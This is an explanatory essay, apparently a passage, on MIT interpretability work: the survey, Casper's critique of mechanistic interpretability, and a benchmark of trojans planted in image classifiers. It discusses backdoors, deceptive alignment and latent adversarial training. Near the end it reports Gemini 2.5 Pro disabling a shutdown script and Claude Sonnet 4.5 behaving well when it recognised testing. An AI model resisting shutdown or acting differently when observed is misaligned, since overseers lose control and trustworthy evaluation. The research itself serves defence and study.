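# The MIT Algorithmic Alignment Group on Interpretability: The "Toward Transparent AI" Survey, the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence and the Trojan Benchmark

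## The survey and its classification of methods

Interpretability research tries to describe what an AI system computes in terms a human can understand. In 2022 and 2023, members of Dylan Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT and collaborators elsewhere produced three connected works on the subject. The first, *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho et al., 2023), surveys more than 300 works on the inner structure of neural networks. Tilman Räuker, Anson Ho, Stephen Casper and Hadfield-Menell wrote the survey, circulated a version in 2022 and presented it at an IEEE conference held from 8 to 10 February 2023 in Raleigh, North Carolina.

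On 9 February, during that conference, Casper began a series of essays on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety. He signed the opening post, *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* (2023), as "scasper". He planned twelve parts, but the index of *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* now lists fifteen. He wrote that all "opinions, hot takes, and mistakes" in the series were his own, so it presents his views and not those of his coauthors or the group. In the third work, *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted bugs in an image classifier and measured which tools helped people find them. Seven researchers at MIT, Tsinghua University and Peking University wrote the paper, posted it in February 2023 and published it later that year at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

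This work is motivated by a concern that test scores can hide a model's flaws. Models are usually judged by counting their mistakes on held-out data, but Casper points out that any evaluation short of deployment is only a proxy for how a model will behave, and that a test set can miss bias or deception and sometimes even reward it. Suppose someone trains a classifier to tell wolves from dogs, and most of the wolves in the photographs stand on snow. If the test photographs come from the same collection, a network that detects snow will score very well. Other failures depend on features that are missing from the test set. One of the bugs that Casper and colleagues planted makes the network classify an image as a bullfrog whenever it contains a small smiley-face patch. Ordinary test photographs have no such patch, so testing on them wouldn't trigger the bug.

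### Neurons, circuits and trojans

A neural network is a very long chain of simple arithmetic. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes in numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function $\varphi$:

$$a = \varphi(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The output $a$ is the neuron's activation on that input. Training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with each new input. The activations of a whole layer form a vector, which is the network's internal representation of the input at that layer (the survey also calls this a "latent" representation). Large networks have billions of weights, and nobody chose any of them by hand, so a person can have every number in the network and still not know how it works.

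A circuit is a small subnetwork, made up of some neurons and the weights between them, that is said to carry out one identifiable task. In *Zoom In*, Chris Olah and colleagues (2020) described a circuit in an image classifier where a neuron that responds to cars receives strong positive weights from a window-detecting neuron for the upper part of the picture and from a wheel-detecting neuron for the lower part. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's computations as an algorithm, usually by studying circuits like this one. Räuker and colleagues suggest that one concrete version of this goal is to convert the network into pseudocode that a human can read.

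The smiley-face bug is a trojan, or backdoor: a planted bug that ties a specific feature of the input, the trigger, to an unexpected output. It is also a handy example for telling apart two large families of tools. Feature attribution methods, also called saliency methods, start from a given input and mark the parts of it that influenced the output. In the simplest version the user takes the derivative of the "bullfrog" score $s$ with respect to each pixel, $\partial s/\partial x_i$, and colours in the pixels where it is large. This could well light up the smiley face, but only for a user who already has a picture with a smiley face in it. Feature synthesis needs no such picture. The user starts from noise, or from an image generator, and adjusts the input to push the score up:

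$$x^* = \arg\max_x \,[\,s(x) - \lambda R(x)\,]$$

Here $R$ is a penalty that keeps the image from turning into noise, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. If this works, something like a smiley face appears, even though nobody supplied one. The same procedure works for the activation of a single neuron deep inside the network and produces a picture of what that neuron responds to.

### How the survey sorts the methods

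Räuker and colleagues define an interpretability method broadly, as any process that describes an AI system's computations in terms a human can understand. Their survey covers only inner interpretability, meaning methods aimed at a network's internal parts and representations. It excludes methods for explaining the training data, the inputs, the outputs or the network as a whole, and therefore most of the saliency literature. In their announcement, *A survey on over 300 works about interpretability*, they explain that they focused on inner methods because these are popular and have some uses of their own, not because they consider them more valuable than the rest. Casper's personal view is looser. In *EIS II*, the second post of his sequence, he reports drafting a definition that would have covered any method that helps people predict or describe something new about a system. He then stopped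 caring about definitions, because an engineer can treat both a test score and a circuit diagram as information about the model.

The survey classifies methods first by the part of the network they help explain (weights, neurons, subnetworks or representations) and then by when they are applied. Intrinsic methods act during training to make the network easier to study, while post hoc methods work on a network that has already been trained. This order puts intrinsic and post hoc methods for the same part side by side, which is useful because they can be combined. Räuker and colleagues note that almost any intrinsic method could be used with almost any post hoc one, yet most researchers study them separately. For example, an engineer might train a network to use few connections and then look for circuits among those that remain.

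| Part explained | Intrinsic methods | Post hoc methods | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Continual learning | Weight masks | Frivolous weights |
| Neurons | Continual learning | Dataset-based analysis, feature synthesis, ablation, gradient-based attribution | Polysemantic neurons, frivolous neurons |
| Subnetworks | Sparsity, modularity | Partitioning into modules, circuit analysis | |
| Representations | Self-explaining models, adversarial training, disentanglement | Concept vectors, probing, comparison between networks | |

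The study of tokens and attention in transformers, the architecture behind language models, also belongs under representations and has both intrinsic and post hoc forms. Circuit analysis is one of the resulting 21 headings. The announcement emphasizes this count because its authors thought that people in AI safety had come to treat circuits as if they were the whole field.

### Weights and neurons

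A weight mask is a set of switches, one for each weight. The user supplies a trained network and a narrow task, such as recognising one class of image, and then trains the switches $m$ while leaving the weights $w$ alone:

$$\min_m \; L_{\text{task}}(m \odot w) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

The first term is the error on the task with the switched-off weights removed ($\odot$ multiplies each weight by its switch), and the second penalizes every switch left on. The result is a small set of weights that is enough for the task. However, a subnetwork that does the task in isolation doesn't show that the full network does it the same way. Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, found masks that turned a large network with random, untrained weights into a competent image classifier, so the learning had happened in the search for the mask.

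Many trained networks contain what the survey calls frivolous weights and neurons, which an engineer can delete with almost no loss because they do nothing important or because other parts duplicate them. Deleting them helps make a network smaller, but they complicate interpretability research, since a researcher can spend weeks explaining a component that makes no difference to the output. Räuker and colleagues give the same warning about transformers, where many attention heads (the units that move information between words) can be pruned and may not be worth interpreting.

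For single neurons the most direct approach is to see what they respond to. Network dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, does this with a large set of images in which people have outlined and labelled objects, parts, textures and colours. In an image network a neuron produces a grid of activations across the picture. The method keeps the region $A$ where the activation is strongest and compares it with the region $C$ that a person has labelled, for example, "lamp":

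$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|}$$

A score of 1 means that the regions coincide, and 0 that they do not overlap. Each neuron gets the label with the highest score, if that score passes a threshold. The method is limited by its list of labels, because a neuron that tracks something nobody outlined will get a wrong label or none. Another limit appeared in language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found neurons that seemed to encode one clear concept on one dataset and a different concept on another.

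Some of that trouble comes from polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found one that fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A person who looks at the ten images that activate it most strongly may see ten cats and call it a cat neuron, missing its response to cars.

Dissection yields only a correlation, whereas ablation tests cause and effect. The user sets a neuron's activation to zero, runs the network again and records what gets worse. If the neuron detects dogs, performance should fall on dogs but not on teapots. A null result is hard to interpret, however, because two neurons may do the same job. Removing either one then changes nothing, and a user who tests them one by one could conclude that neither matters.

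### Subnetworks and representations

One hope for interpreting larger parts of a network is that it divides into modules, each with its own function. Intrinsic methods build this separation into the architecture or encourage it during training. Post hoc methods try to group a trained network's neurons by the weights between them or by their responses to data. Räuker and colleagues report very limited success with these post hoc groupings.

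Circuit analysis covers less of the network. The researcher picks one behaviour and traces the few neurons and weights that seem responsible for it, using masks, ablation, synthesis and dataset examples. The result is a diagram of how those neurons connect and an explanation of how they produce the behaviour, as with the car detector above. By 2022 most of the successes had come from toy models and long hours of expert work, and "Toward Transparent AI" argued that the approach would need automation before it could improve models in practical use.

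The methods for representations treat a whole layer's activations as a point in space and look for meaningful directions in that space. To find a concept vector for "striped", a user runs striped images and random images through the network, collects the activations $h$ at one layer, and fits a flat boundary between the two sets. The concept vector $v$ is perpendicular to that boundary. To test whether the network's "zebra" score $s$ rises as the activations move along $v$, the user computes $\nabla_h s \cdot v$. Since $v$ can mix many neurons, the method does not need any single neuron to mean "striped", which avoids part of the polysemanticity problem.

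Interpreting directions instead of individual neurons only partly avoids the mixing of concepts. A layer with $n$ neurons can have only $n$ linearly independent directions, and Räuker and colleagues cite evidence that networks represent many more useful concepts than that. The directions therefore overlap, so moving activations along the direction for "striped" also affects other concepts. They also cite a finding that one direction can represent unrelated concepts, depending on how far along it the activations lie.

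Probing tests whether a layer holds a given kind of information. Researchers collect examples that vary in the property of interest, such as sentences with singular and plural subjects, run them through the network, and save the activations. They then train a small separate model, the probe, to predict the property from those activations. If the probe does well, the information is there in some form. A probe may fail, however, because it is too simple to read information that is present. It may also succeed on information that the network carries but never uses, so later researchers paired probes with controls and with experiments that change the data and measure the effect on performance.

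### Links to robustness and other fields

An adversarial example is an input altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network produce a wrong output. Adversarial training trains the network on such examples to make it robust. Räuker and colleagues classify adversarial training as an intrinsic interpretability method, although it appears to be security work, and they draw four links between adversarial robustness and interpretability.

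More interpretable networks tend to be more robust. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which constraining a network's input gradients (the quantities behind saliency maps) during training made it more resistant to attack. More robust networks also tend to be more interpretable. After adversarial training, images synthesised to show what a neuron responds to become much easier for people to recognise. Interpretability tools can also help someone design an attack, and a successful attack is good evidence that the tool's account of the network was right. Finally, adversarial examples can serve as interpretability tools, since an input that fools the network reveals something about the features it relies on. Methods for detecting trojans belong to this last category.

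The two practical links seem better supported, because a working attack demonstrates them directly. The other two are correlations that a common cause could explain. Both kinds of training also push networks toward smoother functions, which might improve robustness and legibility separately. Robustness may also reduce accuracy, because a network may have to give up features that predict the right answer but mean nothing to a person.

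"Toward Transparent AI" tentatively claims to be the first work to cover a number of these connections, which extend beyond robustness. Continual learning aims to teach a network new tasks without erasing old ones, and many of its techniques reserve certain weights or neurons for certain tasks. Knowing which parts are reserved for which tasks tells a researcher something about what those parts do, so continual learning appears twice in the table. Frivolous neurons connect modularity and compression, because a set of redundant neurons amounts to a module that an engineer can prune, and a pruned network leaves less to explain. The survey also includes work on the human visual system because networks built to resemble it are more robust, and adversarially trained networks are better models of it.

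### How later reviews divide the field

Much of the field has since turned to language models, and the categories have changed accordingly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), which Casper co-wrote, is the closest thing to a successor. About thirty researchers from 18 organisations took part. According to the post announcing the paper, Apollo Research synthesised their views on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, and the result does not necessarily reflect the views of any one researcher.

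"Toward Transparent AI" groups methods by whether they explain weights, neurons, subnetworks or representations. Sharkey and colleagues instead divide the work by where the researcher starts. In reverse engineering, researchers break the network into components, propose what each one does, and then check the proposal. In concept-based work, they start with an idea humans already have and search for the components that represent it. This second group includes probes and concept vectors, which the 2022 table places next to disentanglement. Circuit discovery was one of 21 headings in the earlier survey and is now a main line of research with its own standard procedure.

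The biggest newcomer is sparse dictionary learning, and its usual instrument is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations $x$ as a combination of a few features from a long learned list:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$, which keeps the rewritten activations $\hat{x}$ close to the originals and nearly all the entries of $f$ at zero. The list $f$ is usually much longer than $x$. Researchers hope that each entry will represent one concept, even though the underlying neurons each represent several. Under the 2022 scheme, an SAE would be a post hoc method for representations. It would also be closely related to disentanglement, the older effort to train networks whose neurons each match one concept. The survey cites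 a theorem that no unsupervised disentanglement method can be sure of recovering the true underlying factors without built-in assumptions about the model and the data. SAEs do assume sparsity, but whether that is the right assumption for language models is an empirical question.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose reserving the word "mechanistic" for explanations that concern the model itself, trace causes through its internal parts and could turn out false. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a post responding to essays by the researchers Neel Nanda and Leo Gao, distinguishes approaches by their aims. "Ambitious" interpretability seeks a full understanding of networks from the bottom up, while "pragmatic" interpretability starts from safety tasks where success is measurable. The pragmatic approach is close to what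 Räuker and colleagues asked of the field in 2022, when they called its status quo largely unproductive.

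## The argument that interpretability must prove useful on engineering tasks

One problem, according to Räuker and colleagues, is that interpretability researchers mistake hypotheses for conclusions. If a researcher synthesises an image that strongly activates a neuron and the image looks like a dog, the claim that the neuron detects dogs is still a hypothesis. It becomes more credible if researchers use it to make a prediction that could prove false and the prediction holds. Even then, the test supports the claim only for the kind of data it used.

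Explanations that look right are sometimes wrong. Räuker and colleagues cite *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), in which Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and found that some saliency methods still produced much the same maps. Such maps can hardly explain what the network learned, since they look much the same after everything it learned has been removed. Räuker and colleagues want interpretations to come with some measure of confidence, which researchers can get by, for example, comparing against a random baseline or looking for cases where the interpretation fails.

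In his sequence, Casper goes further and judges an interpretation by whether an engineer can use it, because a falsifiable prediction can still be useless.

### What counts as a test

The weakest evaluations rely on the researcher's intuition that the output looks convincing. Casper found published frameworks that include this as a formal criterion called "persuadability", roughly how satisfied people feel with an explanation.

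Many other evaluations are quantitative but weak or improvised. For example, a researcher might show that the supposed dog neuron fires more on photographs of dogs than on other photographs. This tests a real prediction, but a neuron could pass while doing something more complicated, and nobody has yet used the finding for anything. Casper counts his own earlier study of neuron clusters, which relied solely on proxy measures, among these weak evaluations. When each paper uses a different test, researchers can also choose one that makes their method look good.

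Stephen Casper wants interpretability tools to be tested on engineering tasks, where they can be compared with any other method of doing the same job. He accepts three kinds of task. A tool can help people predict how a model will behave on new inputs, as when they look for a planted trojan. It can guide an edit that changes the model's behaviour as intended. It can also let an engineer replace the network with a simpler, reverse-engineered program.

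To show how far the field was from this, Casper took every paper at NeurIPS 2021 with "interpretability" in its title. There were four, and he thought none had an evaluation that would convince an engineer. The sample is small, though he didn't hand-pick it. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Some 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test whether their explanations were faithful to the model, but only 11% included a user study. These percentages are rough, since the language model's answers matched the researchers' in 88% of only 25 spot checks. Still, it seems that by then most authors ran some kind of test, but few checked whether their explanations helped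 people.

### One yardstick for hard and easy methods

In *EIS II* Casper tells a parable based on a real failure from 2015, when users found that a Google image-recognition system often labelled black people as gorillas. Alice, a brilliant mechanistic researcher, identifies neurons and weights that seem to process human and gorilla faces, and publishes a detailed hypothesis with five types of evidence. When another researcher edits the model as her hypothesis suggests, it labels many gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks at the training data, notices a striking lack of black people, and proposes retraining on more representative data, which mostly fixes the problem.

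Casper invented the ending, so the story isn't evidence of how often Bob's approach beats Alice's. It illustrates how a paper's grade depends on what the paper is compared with. Alice's paper looks excellent when judged only against other circuit analyses, and only the comparison with Bob shows that she chose the worse way to fix the model. One reader added that Google's actual fix, at least as of 2018, was cruder than Bob's, because it just prevented the system from labeling anything a gorilla.

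Another reader argued that early electric cars were worse than petrol cars in every respect except their promise, but people judged them by a separate standard and the patience proved justified. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 dialogue between Ryan Greenblatt, Neel Nanda and other safety researchers, contains a decent answer. A sceptical participant was happy to subsidise mechanistic work before it became competitive, much as a government might protect a young industry, provided that someone eventually compares it with other methods. On this view, a young method can be given time and money but should still be judged by the same standard as its competitors.

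### The charges against mechanistic interpretability

Casper's most specific criticism was of circuits research in the AI safety community, starting with cherry-picking. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Chris Olah and colleagues displayed synthesised images that are easy to describe. Casper, who often works with such images, pointed readers to OpenAI Microscope, a public collection where random examples from a deep layer look much less clear. A large network contains so many possible subnetworks that a researcher who searches long enough will probably find one that is easy to explain, and Casper objected that circuit papers did not correct statistically for this search. Räuker and colleagues suggest that researchers also report how a method performs on neurons or tasks chosen at random, or chosen by someone trying to make it fail.

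*Feature Visualization* gave the example of a neuron whose synthesised images seemed to show cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues supported this interpretation with real photographs that activated the neuron, and Casper asked why one shouldn't just use the photographs. Judy Borowski and colleagues had already compared the two methods in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). They showed people either synthesised or natural images that strongly activated part of a network, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it too. People were right 82% of the time with the synthesised images and 92% with the natural ones, where guessing would give 50%.

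A commenter replied that photographs can mislead, because Olah and colleagues had shown neurons that fire on similar photographs but, according to the synthesised images, respond to different details in them. Casper agreed that synthesised images can supplement photographs but still wanted a task-based test. It also matters that Borowski and colleagues asked only about ordinary photographs, which contain no trojan triggers.

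Two further criticisms of mechanistic interpretability, that it relies on toy tasks and on expert labour, form a single argument. Researchers first come up with a hypothesis about the algorithm a network runs, then check it. Casper thought the checking was tractable. Coming up with the hypothesis resembles program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, which computer scientists have found very hard to scale. If the network does something as simple as modular addition, a human expert can guess the algorithm, which removes the hard step. But a problem that a person can solve with a short program doesn't need a neural network. Casper concluded that automating the search for hypotheses was the only mechanistic work the safety community should prioritise.

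Several people thought Casper had overstated this. One commenter pointed out that toy problems have often led to theories that later solved real ones. Casper did not dispute this in principle, but said that six years of circuits research had shown no clear trend toward competitive engineering. Another commenter thought full automation was too high a bar and asked only that human labour grow far more slowly than the network. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Casper on the podcast AXRP in 2023, noted that an interpreter has the network's weights as well as the task and examples of inputs and outputs that someone writing a program from scratch would have. Filan compared a realistic goal to a type checker, which catches certain errors in code without explaining what the whole program does. Casper liked the idea but couldn't think of good existing examples.

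The last charge, that mechanistic interpretability had produced no competitive tools, drew the least disagreement. In the 2023 dialogue, even the defender of mechanistic interpretability agreed that it wasn't yet useful for anything outside interpretability. Casper told Filan that he had once listed 21 or 22 papers with results an engineer ought to care about, and that most came from outside the safety community. He called the list subjective and incomplete.

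Casper did not oppose exploratory research. He wrote that engineers play with toy models all the time, but he objected that such work took up most of the field's effort and that researchers often couldn't say how it might lead to anything practical. He gave Filan three reasons for favoring practical work: powerful AI might arrive soon, the safety community leaned too far toward basic science, and practical tasks show researchers whether they are making progress. The third reason seems the strongest because it holds regardless of one's views on timelines or the right balance of research.

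### Old ideas under new names

Casper also accused safety researchers of renaming other people's work. Machine-learning researchers had written about "entangled" representations since at least 2012. Olah and colleagues later used the terms "polysemantic" neurons and "superposition" for much the same thing, and said little about the earlier work. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic introduced the softmax linear unit, which reduces the mixing of concepts by making neurons in a layer compete to activate. Disentanglement researchers already knew that this kind of competition, called lateral inhibition, could help.

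Filan objected that the softmax paper mentions lateral inhibition, so the team had hardly reinvented it. Casper accepted that they probably knew the older work, but complained that people in the wider community read papers from a few well-known labs and miss equally relevant ones from elsewhere. As a counterexample to his own view, he said that Turing machines and the lambda calculus both describe computation, and that the subject is arguably richer for having both.

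Commenters on the sequence made a similar point, and one asked for a concrete case of the new vocabulary leading someone to repeat an existing experiment. Casper replied that it had confused him personally and that the disentanglement literature had produced more working methods. That is a fair case for reading more widely, but no one knows how much research time the split has wasted.

### Deceptive alignment as a kind of trojan

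The usual defence of mechanistic interpretability is that some failures don't show in a model's behaviour until it is too late. The standard example is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during development and pursues other aims once it can. Evan Hubinger and colleagues originally defined it in 2019 as the case where a model has a goal that extends beyond the current round of training, understands that its developers are selecting it for a different goal, and expects them to modify it if it reveals its own. Paul Christiano gave the extreme example of a model that could behave perfectly until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody knows how to factor it. Testers could not trigger the bad behaviour because they could not supply the factors.

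Casper argues in *EIS VIII* (2023) that an engineer who has to repair a deceptively aligned model can ignore its motives. The engineer's problem is a harmful behaviour whose trigger is hard to find during development, and probably a substantial amount of internal machinery that carries it out. Trojans fit nearly the same description, so working on methods to find and remove them is practice for the harder case. The Alignment Research Center uses the same comparison in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* to motivate theorems about backdoors, but cautions that the theorems' relevance depends on how strong the analogy is.

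In the comments on Casper's post, Charlie Steiner listed weaknesses in the analogy between trojans and deception. Someone hunting for a trojan in an image classifier may know which wrong label to look for, while nobody has an equally clear description of what deception looks like. Many detectors rely on odd statistics left behind by poisoned training data, whereas deception would presumably come from the model's normal reasoning. A deceptive model also might never switch abruptly to harmful behavior, since it could be helpful or harmful from one moment to the next, depending on which better manages the humans watching it. Casper agreed with most of this and added the point about gradual change to his post. Given these concessions, success against trojans looks necessary but far from sufficient for a tool meant to catch deception.

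His preferred remedy doesn't require anyone to understand the machinery. Ordinary adversarial training alters a network's inputs, whereas latent adversarial training alters its internal activations. Write the early layers as $f$ and the later layers as $g$, so that the output for an input $x$ is $g(f(x))$. Training then solves

$$\min_{f,\,g} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

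where $y_i$ is the correct answer, $\mathcal{L}$ measures the error, and $\delta_i$ is the most damaging nudge to the internal activations within a size limit $\epsilon$. In Christiano's example, nobody can show the model the factors of RSA-2048, but a nudge might put it in the state it would be in if it had seen them. Casper describes this as giving the model hallucinations.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. They planted eight trojans in an image classifier, then trained it further on clean data without triggers. They scored each method by the trade-offs it offered between accuracy on normal images and resistance to failure. On this measure, latent adversarial training improved on ordinary adversarial training by 68% for trojans triggered by a pasted patch, but by only 1.5% for trojans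 triggered by natural objects. For a text classifier, the gain in trojan removal was 1.0%. Some configurations of both methods made a trojaned language model more susceptible to its trojan. Casper and colleagues chose which layer to perturb by trying several and looking for good performance on clean data and good robustness, and this selection is harder when the failure really is unforeseen.

Filan's more basic worry was that almost any output is right in some situation, so training a model to resist a hallucinated reason for an action seems to require knowing whether the reason was good. Casper agreed that developers who could always recognise bad behaviour might just filter it out, but said that having humans check every output is too expensive. Latent training therefore removes the need to search for a trigger, but someone still has to define what counts as failure.

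### Usefulness now or understanding first

By late 2025 a leading mechanistic interpretability team had accepted the demand for practical tests. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda explained why his group at Google DeepMind had turned away from complete reverse engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Nanda and colleagues, advises researchers to choose a measurable task that stands in for a real safety goal and to try the simplest methods first. It thanks Casper among those who had made these points earlier. In one experiment it describes, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied, so they did not need to examine the network's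 internals.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, turn the same preference into a criterion for judging papers. They ask how precisely a paper specifies an action that someone outside interpretability could take, and how well it shows that the action works. They count latent adversarial training as a success for interpretability because it builds on findings about how networks represent concepts. Casper had promoted it as an alternative to mechanistic analysis, so whether it counts as such a success depends largely on how one defines interpretability.

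In Leo Gao's rival "ambitious" vision, the goal is still to understand networks fully. Nobody in this dispute defends untested explanations. They disagree about how long research may go without practical results, and whether a partial explanation helps against the most dangerous failures.

The 2023 dialogue puts numbers on the second question. Suppose a researcher claims to know what one component of a language model does. Let $L_{\text{model}}$ be the intact model's average error at predicting text, $L_{\text{mean}}$ the error when the component's output is replaced by its average, and $L_{\text{expl}}$ the error when it is replaced by what the explanation predicts. The share explained is then

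$$\frac{L_{\text{mean}} - L_{\text{expl}}}{L_{\text{mean}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

For one well-studied attention head in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, researchers' explanations had scored 77%, or 30–40% when they were more specific. Sceptics objected that most of the predictive gain in any language model comes from basics such as grammar, so on a scale like this GPT-2 Small itself achieves most of the gain of the far more capable GPT-4. An explanation of GPT-4 could score 90% and leave out everything that makes it smart, and perhaps everything that makes it dangerous. One participant roughly estimated that a safety case would need about 99%. The other side answered that 99% was unrealistic for anything as messy as a neural network, and that the differences that matter for safety may lie in a few places which researchers could explain separately. If the sceptics are right, partial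 understanding can still help with everyday debugging but can't rule out deception.

Nanda and colleagues suggest setting a time limit on curiosity-driven work, often about two weeks, and then asking whether it has led to anything testable. Richard Ngo, commenting on their essay, doubted that major discoveries happen this way, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used. The team had already conceded in the essay that this might be true and that its own members disagreed about it. They argued only that the field already has plenty of curiosity-driven research, so the next researcher should lean away from it. Ngo's examples don't really address that claim about the field's current balance of effort.

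Moshkovitz and colleagues also ask for foundations first, but of a different kind from Gao's. They want researchers to say what an explanation is for and how to judge its quality before inventing more methods. They exempt work that studies a model's internals purely for science. In their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 44% didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, yet about three quarters said the methods had helped them at least moderately. Those reports of usefulness are hard to assess unless people can check their explanations.

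In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) wanted both deeper theory and more concrete wins. He credited interpretability with several improvements to AI models, including better image classifiers, but as of August 2025 he couldn't name a success in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its later training and its instructions.

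Nanda and colleagues soon had a candidate in Anthropic's work on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company's alignment tests had found no misaligned behaviour, apparently because the model could tell that it was being tested. Anthropic researchers found a direction in the model's activations that represented this awareness and subtracted it, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They needed only a simple concept vector, not anything like a full account of the network, which favours the pragmatists. But the subtraction removed only part of the awareness, and without a fuller understanding of the model nobody could say what the rate would have been if all of it had been removed.

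## The benchmark: can these tools help people find planted bugs?

Whoever plants a trojan knows which feature triggers which wrong output, so researchers can check whether it has been correctly identified. They usually have no such record of the bugs in a real model. An ordinary test set is little help in finding a trojan, as with the smiley-face patch. Casper and colleagues built their 2023 benchmark around these two facts, and a tool scores well if it helps people identify the trigger.

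*What Do You See?* (2020) had already used trojans this way, testing seven explanation methods on 36 trojaned image classifiers, some with a plain grey square as the trigger. Casper and colleagues wanted to ask ordinary people to find the triggers, so they chose ones people could recognise, such as a strawberry or a fork.

### Planting the trojans

Casper and colleagues started with a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier already trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large public collection. They planted 12 trojans, four of each type, through data poisoning, which meant altering a small part of the training data and then training the network on the whole set for two more epochs, or full passes. They picked each trojan's target class, the wrong answer it was meant to trigger, at random.

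| Type | Trigger | Share of images poisoned | How often the trojan works on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the photograph | 1 in 3,000 | 92–98% |
| Style | A texture applied to the whole photograph | 1 in 3,000 | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | An object that was already in the photograph | About 1 in 1,500 per trojan | 31–43% |

For a patch trojan, the researchers pasted a picture 64 pixels wide at a random place in a photograph 224 pixels wide and changed the photograph's label to the target class. They also varied the patch's colours, added noise and blurred its edges, because otherwise the network might have learned to react to any sharp-edged square. For a style trojan, they used an algorithm to repaint the photograph in a texture such as jellybeans or elephant skin.

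Half of the patch and style trojans work in any photograph, and the other half work only in photographs of one class. A green star, for example, makes the network label a wallet as an orangutan but should not affect how it labels anything else. To teach the network this restriction, Casper and colleagues also pasted the star into photographs of other classes and kept their correct labels.

To plant the fork trojan, Casper and colleagues ran an object detector over the training photographs, picked out images in which it found a fork, and relabelled them "cicada" without changing the images themselves. After training, the network labelled 30.8% of new photographs containing forks "cicada". Casper told Filan that the detector was far from perfect and that forks appear in many shapes, positions and angles, so the network learned trojans of this type less reliably than the patches. They may still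 be the most realistic of the three types, because a network trained on clean photographs learns to associate forks with food in the same way.

Planting all the bugs lowered the network's accuracy on clean images by 2.9 percentage points. An engineer who saw only the final accuracy would have no reason to suspect that a fork in an image could trigger one of the bugs.

### Attribution methods against an edge detector

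Attribution methods need an image to explain, so Casper and colleagues gave them an advantage that a real engineer wouldn't have: 100 photographs that already contained a patch trigger. They ran 16 methods from Captum, a public software library. Ten of the methods use gradients, and the other six change parts of the input and record what happens to the output. To score an attribution map $a$, they made a mask $m$ with a 1 for every pixel of the patch and a 0 everywhere else, and computed the correlation between the two:

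$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(m_i - \bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i - \bar m)^2}}$$

A map that marks only the patch scores 1, and a map unrelated to the patch's position scores about 0. The baseline was an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no information about the network.

Most of the 16 methods struggled to beat the edge detector, both on the ResNet-50 and on a second network, VGG-19. Only occlusion beat it consistently. Occlusion covers one region of the picture at a time and records how much the output changes, which suits a bug that sits in one compact patch. Five other methods did modestly better than the edge detector on average. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion is known to have trouble with very small features, very large ones and sets of several features, so its success here may not carry over to other bugs.

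The scoring is a little harsh. If the network reacts only to the smiley face's mouth, a map that correctly marks only the mouth gets a low score. Filan's more basic objection was that this is a strange way to look for trojans, since anyone who has the photograph can already see the cartoon face on it. Casper agreed that an engineer with such data might do better just to look at it. He thought attribution could still help settle questions of accountability, such as whether a hiring system had relied on an applicant's race.

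### Synthesising a trigger

Synthesis methods don't need a picture of the trigger, but Filan doubted they would find it either. Suppose 1% of the pictures labelled "dog" in a training set actually show a grinning face. A tool that searches for the input with the highest "dog" score will most likely produce a dog, because dogs are the usual cause of a high "dog" score.

One method that can get around this problem came from earlier work by members of the same group. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, set out to make adversarial patches that a person could describe. If an attacker optimises the pixels of a patch directly, the result usually looks like coloured noise. They instead used an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture, and searched for a change $\delta$ to its internal activations:

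$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\Big[\,L\big(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\,y\big) + R\big(A(x,\delta,t,l)\big)\Big]$$

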